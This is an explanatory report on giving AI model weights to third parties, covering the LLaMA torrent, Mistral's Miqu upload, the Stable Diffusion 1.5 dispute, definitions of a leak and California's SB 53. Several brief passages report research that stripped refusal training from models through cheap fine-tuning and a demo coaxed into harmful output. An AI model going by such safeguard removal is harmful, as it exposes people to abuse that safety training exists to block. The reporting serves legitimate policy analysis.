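# Sharing AI model weights with third parties: what counts as a leak, and who answers for onward distribution

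## Model weights, copies and the ways developers share them

A trained AI model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a short description of how to combine them. Most commercial developers keep the weights on machines they control and sell only the model's answers. Some also give full copies to customers, business partners or researchers, and some let anyone download one. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer, alter it and copy it again. In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA language models to approved researchers, and about a week later copies were circulating on public file-sharing networks. Courts, legislators and companies are still working out how to divide responsibility in such cases among the developer, the recipient and the people who spread the copy.

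### What a copy contains

A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through dozens of layers of multiplication by its weights, and converts the result into a prediction of the next piece of text. Training sets the weights. For a large model this costs millions of dollars in computing, and the finished files contain everything that spending produced. The files usually consist of the weights, a small configuration file that gives the number and size of the layers, and a vocabulary table that maps pieces of text to numbers. Free software can run the model from these files without the training data or a connection to the developer.

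The files are large but portable. A model with 70 billion weights (developers usually call them parameters) takes up 140 GB when each weight is stored in 16 bits, or two bytes. That fits on a cheap portable drive and takes about 19 minutes to send over a one-gigabit connection. Running the model is harder than moving it, because the weights have to fit in the processors' memory, and 140 GB requires at least two data-centre chips with 80 GB each.

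Quantisation lowers that barrier by storing each weight with fewer bits, which requires some rounding. Typically the software divides the weights into small blocks, records one scale for each block, and replaces every weight with a small whole number. If the scale is 0.1, a weight of 0.234 is stored as 2 and becomes 0.2 when the model runs. Four bits can represent only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits, yet a large model usually loses little of its ability. At four bits, the 70-billion-parameter model shrinks to 35 GB, plus a few gigabytes for the scales, and fits on a single 48 GB workstation card. Nobody can recover the original weights exactly from the rounded ones, but most uses don't require the originals.

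A holder can also train the model further on new examples, which developers call fine-tuning. This costs far less than the original training, and it can remove safeguards as easily as it adds skills. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment by Lermen and colleagues on Llama 2-Chat 70B, which is the same size as the model in the example. Lermen's team spent less than $200 on computing to undo the training that made the model refuse harmful requests.

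### From API to open release

Developers have options between keeping model weights private and publishing them. Toh and Jain summarise an earlier scale by Irene Solaiman, which runs from a fully closed model through staged release, hosted access and downloadable weights to full openness, with developers trading some control for openness at each point. Sealed deployments and private copies under contract fall between hosted access and public download. This section names six common arrangements, in order of how much control the developer keeps. A readable copy is one whose holder can open and duplicate the files.

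| Arrangement | Who holds a readable copy | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| API (the customer sends requests to the developer's servers) | The developer | Monitor every request, update the model, cut off any customer |
| Hosting by a cloud partner | The developer and, in principle, the host | Update or withdraw the model; monitor and cut off customers as far as the host cooperates |
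| Sealed deployment (encrypted weights on the customer's machines) | The developer; the customer holds files it cannot read | Update the model or withhold the keys; monitor as far as the agreement and the equipment allow |
| Plain copy under contract | The developer and the recipient | Offer updates, demand deletion, sue; no technical control |
| Gated release (download after approval or acceptance of terms) | Every approved applicant | Refuse new applicants, keep a list of names, enforce the terms |
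| Open release | Anyone | Publish a newer version and hope that users switch; enforce whatever terms the licence contains |

A customer can use the same cloud account to reach a model through the developer's API or through cloud hosting. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes in its documentation two ways to buy Anthropic's Claude models. On Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several developers, AWS runs the machines and software that compute the answers. On Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic runs them, and AWS supplies the log-in and billing. According to Anthropic's published comparison, AWS manages usage limits and processes customers' data on Bedrock, while Anthropic does both on its own platform. The customer gets no weights either way, but on Bedrock the developer shares control with another company. OpenAI has made the same choice and, in *OpenAI and AWS expand partnership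 at re:Invent* (2026), lists its frontier models among those developers can use on Bedrock.

A cloud host is therefore a recipient too, in the sense that the weights must be on its machines before it can run them. Whether any of the host's staff could extract a readable file depends on its internal controls. A sealed deployment puts encrypted files in the customer's own building. Only verified hardware can decrypt them, and the deployment relies on that hardware to keep the customer from copying the weights.

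A plain copy shared under contract has no such technical barrier. The French developer Mistral AI shared an early model with customers before a version of it surfaced in 2024 under the name Miqu. A gated release gives the same kind of access to a larger group, often under a standard form instead of a negotiated agreement. Toh and Jain would allow gated downloads for fairly capable models below the frontier, and they count monitoring and revocation among the powers a developer keeps "where gated". Developers do keep those powers over a hosted service, but they lose them once the weights are downloaded, as Toh and Jain's own account of downloaded weights shows. A developer can screen who gets the file, but the gate has no effect on what an approved applicant does with it.

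### What the developer gives up

A developer that hosts its model can watch for abuse, limit how fast anyone uses it, investigate suspicious accounts, cut them off, fix a safeguard or retire the model. Toh and Jain point out that the developer loses these powers over a copy once someone downloads the weights. The holder can fine-tune that copy, merge it with other models, quantise it, connect it to tools as an autonomous agent and pass it on, all without the developer's cooperation or knowledge.

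Toh and Jain direct this argument at the open release of frontier models, but the loss happens with each copy shared. A bank with one private copy has the same technical freedom as a member of the public with a downloaded one. The two cases differ in how many holders there are, what each has promised, and whether the developer knows who they are. These differences are real, but they all concern people and agreements. A developer that asks for its copy back cannot be sure that the recipient kept no duplicate.

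The loss also makes the developer's safety testing from before the transfer less reliable. The developer tested one version of the model. A recipient who fine-tunes it has a different model, which might fail the same tests, and nobody has to run them again. Many developers also let customers fine-tune hosted models through an API, and Toh and Jain cite work by Zhan and colleagues, who removed a closed model's protections this way. The host, however, can detect the attempt and withdraw the altered model.

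Toh and Jain accept that sharing weights also has benefits for all but the most capable models: private use on local machines, adaptation to neglected languages and specialist fields, reproducible research, independent auditing, and less dependence on a few suppliers. Several of these benefits exist only because the developer cannot interfere. For example, a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment in five years needs a model that nobody can change or retire.

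### Why customers want models on their own machines

Demand for local control grew during 2026, and the plainest reason is legal. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) points to public bodies, regulated industries and countries whose laws require certain data to stay on the premises. It names the Turkish bank Akbank, the Brazilian legal-technology company Forlex and the oil company Petrobras as organisations looking to run Claude in their own data centres. (Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, has Akbank already using the service, which goes further than Amazon's wording.)

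Distrust of the developers is another reason. In June 2026 Anthropic changed its policy for its Fable model so it could keep usage logs for 30 days to guard against novel attacks, and some customers objected. According to Reuters' *Palantir, Nvidia curb AI model use over data fears, The Information reports* (2026), the software company Palantir pressed for irrevocable guarantees that Anthropic would retain nothing. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton barred Anthropic's commercial model from its proprietary cybersecurity work, and the chipmaker Nvidia limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive tasks and used its own Nemotron models internally. These details come from unnamed people. Anthropic and OpenAI say they do not train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees.

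SiliconANGLE's *Open-weight AI models drive shift to data control* (2026) reported that Together AI, a company that sells access to open models, promotes them for savings as well as control. Some usage figures are consistent with the claim about savings. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that models with downloadable weights processed 56% of the production text passing through the AI gateway of the software company Vercel in August 2026, for 14% of the estimated spending. Because a gateway forwards requests to models that other companies host, these figures are better evidence of demand for cheap models than of a move to running models locally.

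Customers can meet most of these needs without a readable copy of the weights. A bank that must keep its data in the building needs the computing to happen there, but someone else can operate the machines. A customer needs the weights if it wants to modify the model freely, run it with no outside connection, or be sure of keeping it after the supplier withdraws. US government agencies can get this control with open models. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a Palantir product that lets agencies train Nemotron models on isolated systems and own the resulting weights.

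### What "on-premises" means in company announcements

The term "on-premises" covers very different arrangements and does not by itself show that a developer has transferred weights. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with the computer maker Dell to bring its coding agent, Codex, to "hybrid and on-premises" environments. The companies planned to connect Codex to data that customers store on Dell systems and to explore links between Dell's equipment and "API-based solutions". The announcement does not mention any transfer of weights.

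AWS and Anthropic's December 2026 offer goes further, because the computing takes place in the customer's data centre. The customer supplies the space and power for what Amazon calls an AI Factory, and AWS installs and operates the machines. Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026) adds that OpenAI's models are becoming available in the same way, and that each installation stays linked to an AWS region for management. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Claude on-premises* finding no statement on who owns the weights and no suggestion that customers could take them away. AWS and Anthropic decide which models run and in which countries.

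On that evidence, an AI Factory is cloud hosting moved into the customer's building. It may also be a sealed deployment, but the security feature that Amazon emphasises, "Zero Operator Access", does not show whether it is. Amazon presents the feature as protecting customers' data from the companies that run the service, whereas a seal on the weights would protect the developer's files from the customer. Cornelißen concludes that such a customer can be much surer that its supplier does not see its data, but no surer that it could carry on if the supplier stopped. He recommends open models for customers who want that second assurance.

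### Two steps and six parties

A private copy becomes public through two separate acts. The developer first deliberately gives a full copy to a recipient it has chosen (the handover). The recipient, or someone inside its organisation, then passes the copy on (onward distribution). Onward distribution can be limited, as when a company sends the files to a contractor. It becomes publication when someone puts the weights where anyone can download them.

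Suppose a developer gives a plain copy to an insurance company for a trial. An engineer there copies the files to a personal drive and gives them to a friend, who uploads them to a public model repository. A stranger downloads them, removes the safeguards and uses the model for fraud. Six parties now have some connection with the harm:

- the developer, which chose the recipient and the form of access;
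- the recipient, here the insurance company, which accepted the terms and controlled who could reach the files;
- the recipient's employee, who may have broken the employer's rules and may never have seen the developer's contract;
- the uploader, who may be that employee or, as here, someone with no agreement with the developer at all;
- the hosting site, which may not know where the files came from;
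- the later user, who did the harm and may be impossible to identify.

One person can fill several of these roles. A later user, for example, becomes an uploader by sharing an altered version. Toh and Jain observe that attribution and accountability weaken each time someone modifies and re-uploads a model. On a peer-to-peer network there may be no hosting site, because the people who download the files also supply them to others.

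An ordinary API customer, by contrast, receives no copy to pass on. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights itself under a licence that lets everyone who downloads them redistribute them. A thief takes weights without ever having had permission to hold them. The insurance company had permission to hold its copy, and perhaps its engineer did too, but neither had permission to publish it. When the developer finds the files in the repository, it can ask the site to remove them, but the copies that strangers have already downloaded will still work.

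## Three cases: LLaMA, Miqu and Stable Diffusion 1.5

The weights of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and Mistral's Miqu in 2024 ended up on public websites after each developer had shared them with a limited group. In 2022, two companies that had both contributed to Stable Diffusion 1.5 disagreed over whether one of them could publish it. The developers' reactions ranged from copyright notices to a joke, but the weights stayed in circulation in all three cases.

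### LLaMA: from application form to torrent

Before anyone outside Meta had LLaMA, the company's staff disagreed about how widely to share it. The researchers in Paris who built the model wanted to release it openly. The New York Times (2023), citing people familiar with the discussions, reported that Meta's legal and policy teams objected. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, that an open approach could draw the attention of regulators who were already scrutinizing the company.

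A few months earlier, in November 2022, Meta had released Galactica, a model trained on scientific texts, and shut it down after three days of criticism for invented research papers and offensive text. According to *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024), Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said Meta restricted LLaMA because of that reaction.

Meta (2023) announced on 24 February 2023 that it was "publicly releasing" LLaMA, but this was a gated release. Academics, industrial laboratories and people affiliated with government or civil society could apply for access through a link in the research paper, and Meta would decide case by case. The licence was for noncommercial use and focused on research. The model came in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights.

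It is unclear how carefully Meta screened applicants. According to a May 2023 New York Times article carried by the NZ Herald, applicants had to give Meta an email address and pass its vetting before they could download the files. The New York Times later reported that 4,000 outside researchers received the model and that Meta had more than 100,000 requests. In July, Meta (2023) gave the same figure for requests but didn't say how many it had approved. If the two numbers cover the same period, Meta accepted about one applicant in 25. They may not, because the 4,000 seems to describe the initial release, and many of the requests could have come after the publicity of the following weeks.

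On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a torrent (a peer-to-peer download) of LLaMA on the message board 4chan. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, compared the files with the official ones and found that they matched, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that one user proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's research page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

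The most detailed account of how the files spread comes from Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn (2023) and published his interview with The Verge in full. When Presser started downloading the torrent, the estimated time was more than 16 hours. The files that had already arrived contained a working download link that Meta had sent to the torrent's creator, who had apparently included it by accident. The link led straight to Meta's servers, which delivered 220 megabytes a second. At 16 bits per weight, the four models total about 236 GB, which would take about 18 minutes to download at that speed.

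Presser told his followers about the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. He then spent 90 minutes copying everything to a Cloudflare storage service that charges no download fees, and changed his download script to fetch the files from there. He assumed thousands of people had got the model this way.

If Presser is right about the link, the first publisher was an approved applicant or someone with access to that applicant's files. Presser did not think a Meta employee was responsible. He expected Meta could identify the applicant by matching the link against its records, although he was guessing about how Meta kept them. Meta refused to discuss with The Verge where the files came from. The applicant had dealt with Meta directly and received the model on Meta's terms. Presser had taken the files from a link meant for someone else, and most of the people who used his script had probably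 never applied.

### Meta's response

Meta did not deny that the model was circulating. In a statement to Vice, it acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness (*Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*). It said it had shared LLaMA in the same way as its earlier language models. On the Monday after the torrent appeared, Reuters reported that Meta would keep giving its models to approved researchers and had no plans to change its approach (Nellis, *Meta will keep releasing AI tools despite leak claims*).

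Meanwhile, Meta tried to have the copies removed. Vice reported that Clement Delangue, the head of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, had posted a notice about one user's LLaMA repository, which Meta had asked to have removed as an unauthorised distribution of its property. Delangue also cautioned users against uploading the weights.

On 20 March OpSec Online, a company acting for Meta (2023), sent GitHub a copyright notice about Presser's repository, llama-dl. OpSec objected to "hosting and/or facilitating the downloading" of LLaMA and asked GitHub to cut off access and take action against the account holder. Other users had made copies of the repository, known as forks. GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network because the network had more than 100 repositories and OpSec alleged that all or most of the forks infringed as much as the original.

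The letter achieved a lot, but only on GitHub. A notice works when a company controls the page or the server, but nobody controlled the torrents. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, later told Goldman that the attempt to keep the model restricted "felt a bit like Swiss cheese".

Researchers who respected Meta's terms ended up with less freedom than people who ignored them. A Stanford University team fine-tuned LLaMA to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the team held back Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was now "in the worst place of all", because most of the public still could not easily use it but any malicious actor who looked for it could. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit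 laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge she worried that disregard for good-faith sharing would make relations between the public and researchers more adversarial and discourage future releases.

Observers disagreed about how much harm would follow. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, predicted a flood of personalised spam and phishing. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan replied, in a blog post cited by The Verge, that people had been forecasting a wave of malicious use for some time, but there seemed to be no documented cases.

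The Stanford team put a demonstration of Alpaca online, and one of its researchers, Moussa Doumbouya, got the chatbot to write racist text and explain how to dispose of a body without being caught. Stanford took the demonstration down, according to the NZ Herald. Doumbouya's tests showed that the model lacked safeguards, but not that anyone had used it to hurt people.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of the US Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Zuckerberg. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks in the first line of their letter. They wrote that the full model had "regrettably, but predictably" appeared on BitTorrent within days of the announcement. They argued that, given how few protections there seemed to be, Meta should have known that LLaMA would spread widely and must have anticipated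 the potential for abuse.

The senators also wrote that Meta had described the release as a leak. The March statements quoted by Vice, Reuters and CyberScoop refer only to people trying to get around the approval process and do not use the word "leak".

Blumenthal and Hawley asked for answers by 15 June. Their questions included:

- whether Meta had assessed, before the release, the likelihood and consequences of LLaMA reaching anyone other than its authorised recipients;
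- how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them;
- what technical and administrative safeguards it had used to prevent public distribution;
- what it had done since to track the model's spread and use, including any takedown notices;
- whether it had considered giving researchers access through an API, or in a restricted environment that Meta ran itself.

When the senators asked about an API, they were questioning Meta's choice to hand over files at all, however well it vetted recipients. They seemed to accept that an API would not suit all research, since they asked when Meta considered full access necessary despite the risk. They also wrote that full access allows research and testing that closed systems do not, and that open models could help prevent a few large companies from dominating the field.

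The senators' criticism had weaknesses. They called Meta's protections minimal in the same letter in which they asked what those protections were. They also combined a complaint about who could get the model with one about what it would do. They noted that ChatGPT refused to write a message in which someone posed as a person's son and asked for money, while LLaMA complied. But training LLaMA to refuse would not have protected a published copy for long, as Lermen's experiment on Llama 2 showed. The senators' examples of what people had already done with LLaMA were also mild: some had used it to generate profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had withdrawn its demonstration.

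The senators had a stronger argument about the timing. Meta had sent complete copies to many people it knew mainly through their applications, and a copy got out within a week. Meta said in its defence that it had handled LLaMA like its earlier models, but that left open whether a much more sought-after model needed different handling.

### How Meta released its next models

Meta's executives came to call it the leaked model, and it was very popular. LeCun told Goldman that he and other leaders were surprised by the demand from researchers and developers, some of whom wrote to urge Meta to open the technology to everyone. A law firm, for example, could then train a specialised version and own the result. Meta's leaders debated the next release in weekly calls. Some worried about how the company could charge for a product that people were used to getting free, and about its legal position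 if someone used the model for hacking. Zuckerberg decided in favour of release.

On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, including its weights, free for research and commercial use. It published a policy prohibiting certain uses and offered the model directly and through Microsoft, Amazon and Hugging Face. It also placed a restriction on companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which Goldman describes as aimed mainly at Meta's large competitors. Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023) reports more than 150,000 download requests in about a week, more than the company had reported for the first model in five months.

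The torrent was only part of the reason for this change. LeCun had argued for openness for years, and the Paris team had wanted an open release from the start. The torrent gave them evidence of demand that they had not had in February. It also showed opponents of an open release that the restrictions had not worked.

Meta continued to publish weights with its Llama 3 models in 2024, but Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported in April that Meta's new model, Muse Spark, was closed. The Decoder added that Meta was offering selected users a private preview through an API, one of the arrangements Blumenthal and Hawley had asked about three years earlier. The move to a closed model followed an expensive reorganisation of Meta's AI work to catch up with its rivals.

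### Miqu: a customer's employee publishes a private copy

Mistral had given its model to far fewer people. On or about 28 January 2024, someone using the name Miqu Dev uploaded a language model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. The same day an anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted a link on 4chan, according to VentureBeat. The upload did not name a developer, but it specified the prompt format that Mistral's models used. The model also performed surprisingly well, approaching OpenAI's GPT-4 on one benchmark. Maxime Labonne, a machine-learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether the name stood for "MIstral QUantized".

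Some users suspected that Mistral itself had published the model. The company had released its Mixtral model by torrent shortly before, so an unexplained upload would have fit its past behavior.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, ended the speculation within days. In a post on X quoted by VentureBeat, he said "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had "trained and distributed quite openly". He explained that Mistral had wanted to start working quickly with a few selected customers, so it had retrained Meta's Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster. That training finished on the day Mistral released Mistral 7B, its first public language model.

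Mensch's phrase "quite openly" is an odd description of a model that only a few selected customers had. He may have meant that Mistral gave them ordinary files with few restrictions, or only that it had made no secret of the model. The difference matters for judging the employee, because a customer who receives files with strict instructions is in a different position from one who receives them casually. Neither VentureBeat nor The Decoder reported what the customers had agreed to, and Mensch did not name the customer or the employee in his post.

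It is not certain who quantised the copy either. One Hugging Face user wrote that Mistral had shared a quantised version with some partners and that this was the file posted online. If so, the employee uploaded the file as the customer had received it. The user offered no evidence, but the claim fits Mensch's wording.

Mistral did not ask Hugging Face to take the model down. Instead, Mensch proposed a change to the model's page under the heading *Might consider attribution*. VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* both treated the proposal as a joke. The Decoder also reported that the company appeared to have no plans to remove the files.

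One Hugging Face user did ask for removal, in a thread called *Ethical issue(s)*, arguing that leaving the model up would disrespect Mistral's contributions to open-source AI and make other companies less willing to share. Most replies were scornful. One person promised to upload the model again if it disappeared, and another planned to share it by torrent. By then Labonne had pointed his readers to a version that another user had converted back to higher precision, a more convenient format for further training.

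Mensch did not explain his relaxed response, but he had little to gain from fighting the leak. The model was old, copies were spreading, and many of Mistral's admirers had come to the company through its open releases. The episode also served as advertising. Mensch ended his post by telling readers to "stay tuned", which VentureBeat took as a hint that Mistral was close to matching GPT-4. A developer whose only valuable model had leaked would have had more reason to send takedown notices.

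Meta also had an interest in the files, because Mistral had built Miqu by retraining Llama 2. Meta's licence for Llama 2 sets terms for "use, reproduction, distribution and modification" (Meta, 2023). When Mistral gave Miqu to its customers, it was already passing on a modified version of weights it had received from Meta. The employee then passed that version on again by uploading it to Hugging Face, on a page that neither company had created.

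A commenter in the *Ethical issue(s)* thread claimed that Llama 2 would not exist without the unauthorised publication of the first LLaMA. That overstates the torrent's effect, since many people at Meta already favoured openness. Still, Mistral could build an early product on Llama 2 only because Meta had decided to let companies use it.

### Stable Diffusion 1.5: two companies and one model

Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions, came from several organizations, whereas LLaMA came from a single company. Patrick Esser of the video-software start-up Runway and Robin Rombach of the university LMU Munich developed it using a large computing cluster owned by another start-up, Stability AI. VentureBeat also credits the volunteer groups EleutherAI and LAION with supporting the work. The model's first public release came in August 2022. Stability AI (2023) later told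 Congress that it had "collaborated with research partners" on that release.

In October 2022 Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its own Hugging Face page. A Hugging Face employee, julien-c, then opened a public discussion there, *Legal issue(s)*, reporting that Stability AI had requested a takedown, "characterizing it as a leak of their IP". Hugging Face was still waiting for a formal legal request and knew nothing of any agreements between Stability AI and Runway. It marked the page as disputed, reserved the right to disable it, and asked both companies to explain themselves, in public if possible.

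Runway's chief executive, who signed as Cris, answered in the same thread. He described version 1.5 as a continuation of research Runway had helped create and publish, and named Esser and Rombach as the developers. The model had come out under an open licence, CreativeML Open RAIL-M. He wrote that there had been "no breach of IP" and thanked Stability AI for its "compute donation". The word "donation" was pointed, because a donor does not normally own what the recipient makes with the gift.

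The Hugging Face employee then updated the report to say that Stability AI's legal team had reversed the request, and closed the discussion. Stability AI did not explain its position there. A commenter said that "Emad", evidently Stability's chief executive Emad Mostaque, had announced the reversal on the chat service Discord.

The exchange left the basis of Stability's complaint unexplained, and other users in the thread offered theories. One argued that version 1.5 was made by further training earlier versions, whose licence let anyone distribute derivatives, so nobody could steal it. Another suggested that Stability's staff had misunderstood the licence or mistaken the files for a different model. A third thought that Stability had wanted to delay the release and that Runway had gone ahead anyway. None of them produced an agreement between the companies, which would most likely show who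 could decide on a release.

In the LLaMA and Miqu cases, nobody argued that the first uploader had the right to publish. Runway, under its own name, argued that it had the right to publish Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stability called that release a "leak" because it claimed control of the model, a claim that Runway rejected and Stability soon stopped pressing. A company that pays for training may see itself as the developer and its partners as recipients, while the partners see themselves as developers who received help. If they don't settle this in writing, they may not discover the disagreement until one of them publishes.

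The question became more serious as people misused the model. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) describes version 1.5 as "particularly implicated" in the production of child sexual abuse material and attributes the model to Runway, with funding from Stability AI. In 2022 each company wanted to control the release. After reports like this one, the same facts bear on which of them should answer for the release.

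Stability AI pursued its complaint further in a dispute over another image model, SDXL. In a separate thread, also titled *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee told a user that a repository contained files matching the company's alleged intellectual property (multimodalart, in *Legal issue(s)*). The employee said the site would make the repository private until the user removed "the leaked model", and the user deleted the SDXL folder. No one in the thread says who first released the files or how that person got them, so this is not a clear case of publication by a recipient. It does show that a hosting site will act on a developer's request when the uploader claims no right to the model.

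### The cases compared

Meta had thousands of recipients and Mistral had a few, but a copy got out in both cases, so the number of recipients made little difference. The developers' responses varied much more.

| | LLaMA (2023) | Miqu (2024) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | About 4,000 outside researchers | "A few selected customers" | Disputed; Runway presented itself as a co-developer |
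| Terms | Noncommercial research licence, with approval case by case | Early access on unreported terms; Meta's Llama 2 licence on the underlying model | Open licence, according to Runway; no agreement between the companies came to light in the dispute |
| Publisher | Unidentified, but apparently had an approved applicant's download link | A customer's employee | Runway, under its own name |
| Developer's response | Meta defended its strategy, disabled the link and sent takedown notices | Mistral confirmed the source and jokingly suggested attribution | Stability AI requested removal of a "leak", then withdrew the request |
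| Outcome | Torrents kept circulating; Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use | Mistral left the files online, and users converted them for further training | The model stayed online after the dispute; reports later linked it to abuse imagery |

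## Whether giving weights to a third party counts as a leak

Mensch used the word "leak" for a customer's employee who uploaded a file that Mistral had deliberately shared. Stability AI used it for Runway's release of a model that Runway had helped to build, and two senators put it in quotation marks when they wrote to Meta about LLaMA. Some of the disagreement in these cases came from missing facts about who had agreed to what. Some of it came from people applying different tests, of which four matter most:

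- permission: whether the rights holder allowed this disclosure;
- secrecy: whether the information is still confidential afterwards;
- control: whether the developer can still stop further copying;
- public availability: whether anyone can now download the weights.

Giving a customer a copy of the weights is not a leak under the permission test, because the developer agreed to it, but it is equivalent to one under the control test, because the developer loses the same control over the weights. Legislators have mostly avoided the word "leak", and their definitions draw on different tests.

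### What each test measures

Permission is the test closest to the ordinary meaning of "leak". By this test, weights that a developer chooses to give to a third party have not leaked. If the recipient's engineer then gives the files to a friend without permission, that is a leak, even if the friend never uploads them. Applying the test requires knowing who holds the rights and what they allowed, which was unclear for both Miqu and Stable Diffusion 1.5.

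Weights can stay secret after they are shared with a third party. If a bank and its supplier both keep the files confidential, outsiders know no more about the weights than they did before. Posting the files as a torrent makes them public, so whoever first posted LLaMA on 4chan ended its secrecy. Presser later copied the files to his own storage, also without Meta's permission, but by then there was little secrecy left to break. Trade-secret law applies a version of this test that also considers how hard the owner tried to keep the secret.

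Defining a leak as any loss of control would make the term too broad to distinguish a developer's decision to share weights from a breach. The developer loses control as soon as it hands over a plain copy, whatever the customer later does with the files, so the definition would count the handover itself as a leak, along with every gated or open release.

Whether the weights are publicly available is the easiest test for a leak to check and the one that matters most to strangers, who can use the model only if they can get it. But this test does not distinguish Meta's authorised release of Llama 2 from the unauthorised torrent of LLaMA. It also misses private onward distribution. An employee could sell a copy to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service, and the buyer would have strong reason to keep the sale secret.

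| Test | Developer hands over a plain copy | Recipient secretly passes it to one outsider | Recipient publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Allowed | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Secrecy | Intact if the recipient keeps the files confidential | Weakened | Gone |
| Control | Lost | Already lost | Already lost |
| Public availability | No | No | Yes |

The best of the four definitions is the one based on permission, because only it identifies a breach. Control is a better guide to what a developer loses by handing over its weights. A developer can truthfully deny having leaked its model even after giving up the power to prevent a leak.

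### A bank, a gated release and an early upload

If a developer gives a bank a plain copy of its weights under a confidentiality agreement, this is a leak only under the control test. The developer allowed the disclosure, the weights are still secret, and the public cannot download them. If the bank later moves the files to an outside contractor's servers, whether that is a leak under the permission test depends on whether the agreement lets the bank use contractors. The bank may see the move as routine outsourcing while the developer sees it as a leak.

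A gated release to thousands of researchers is not a leak under the permission test either, because Meta approved the people who received LLaMA. Whether the weights remain secret is much more doubtful. Each of some 4,000 recipients may have accepted the same terms, but the weights stay confidential only if all of them honour those terms. Calling the weights secret at that point describes what the developer asked for more than what is actually the case. A later torrent is still a leak under the permission test, because it gives the public access that the developer has not authorised.

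The tests also give different results if a recipient uploads a model the day before its planned open release. The upload is a leak because the developer has not yet allowed publication. But the developer was about to give up secrecy and control, and a day later anyone can download an identical file with a valid licence. The practical damage is usually small: a spoiled launch, and some users who have the weights without the accompanying documents.

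The harm is larger if the developer would have used the last day before release. A late safety test might have led it to delay, and the upload removes that option. The uploaded file might also be an earlier version that the developer never meant to publish, in which case the official release does not make up for the leak.

### California: a handover is a deployment

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The act, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A developer that gives one bank a copy of its weights has therefore deployed the model, just as if it had opened an API to the public.

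The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must cover the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on using it. A large developer, one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also include summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property.

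Only a new or modified model triggers the report, so sharing an existing model in a new way does not. If a developer has offered a model through an API for six months and then gives a customer the weights, its report was probably due when the API opened. On that reading, giving the customer the weights requires no further report, even though it ends the developer's control.

Under SB 53, giving a model to a third party is not deployment if the third party's "primary purpose" in receiving it is to develop or evaluate it. Whether a research copy falls within this exception depends on the research. A safety institute that tests whether the model can help with biological weapons is evaluating it, and a contractor that improves the model's programming skills for the developer is developing it, so giving either of them a copy is not deployment. Economists who use the model to sort a million job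 advertisements are also doing research, but they are using the model as a tool, so giving them a copy is deployment.

A university team that fine-tunes its own version, as Stanford did with LLaMA, is harder to classify. The exception covers work on "the frontier model", which suggests the original rather than a model derived from it, and the main definition of deployment includes "modification". The answer would probably depend on the team's main purpose. The exception depends on what recipients intend to do with the weights, not on how exposed the weights are, even though all these recipients could upload the files equally easily.

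Large developers must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. It must cover their cybersecurity practices for protecting "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised modification or transfer by "internal or external parties". A recipient of the weights could well count as an external party. SB 53 does not define "unreleased". A copy held by a safety institute is presumably still unreleased. A copy held by a paying customer is unreleased if the word means "not public", but perhaps not if it means "not yet deployed". The first reading fits the purpose better, since a customer's private copy still needs protection.

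### When a California developer must report

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. One kind covers model weights being accessed, modified or exfiltrated (moved out of a system) without authorisation, but only if this "results in death or bodily injury".

Suppose an evaluator's employee uploads a frontier model on a Monday and thousands of people download it by Friday. The downloaders have unauthorised access, and the upload is probably an exfiltration too, even though the employee had permission to open the files. But the developer has nothing to report under this heading, because nobody has been hurt. If someone uses a copy to injure a person eight months later, the duty to report arises when the developer discovers the incident. By then, the developer may be unable to tell which copy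 the attacker used.

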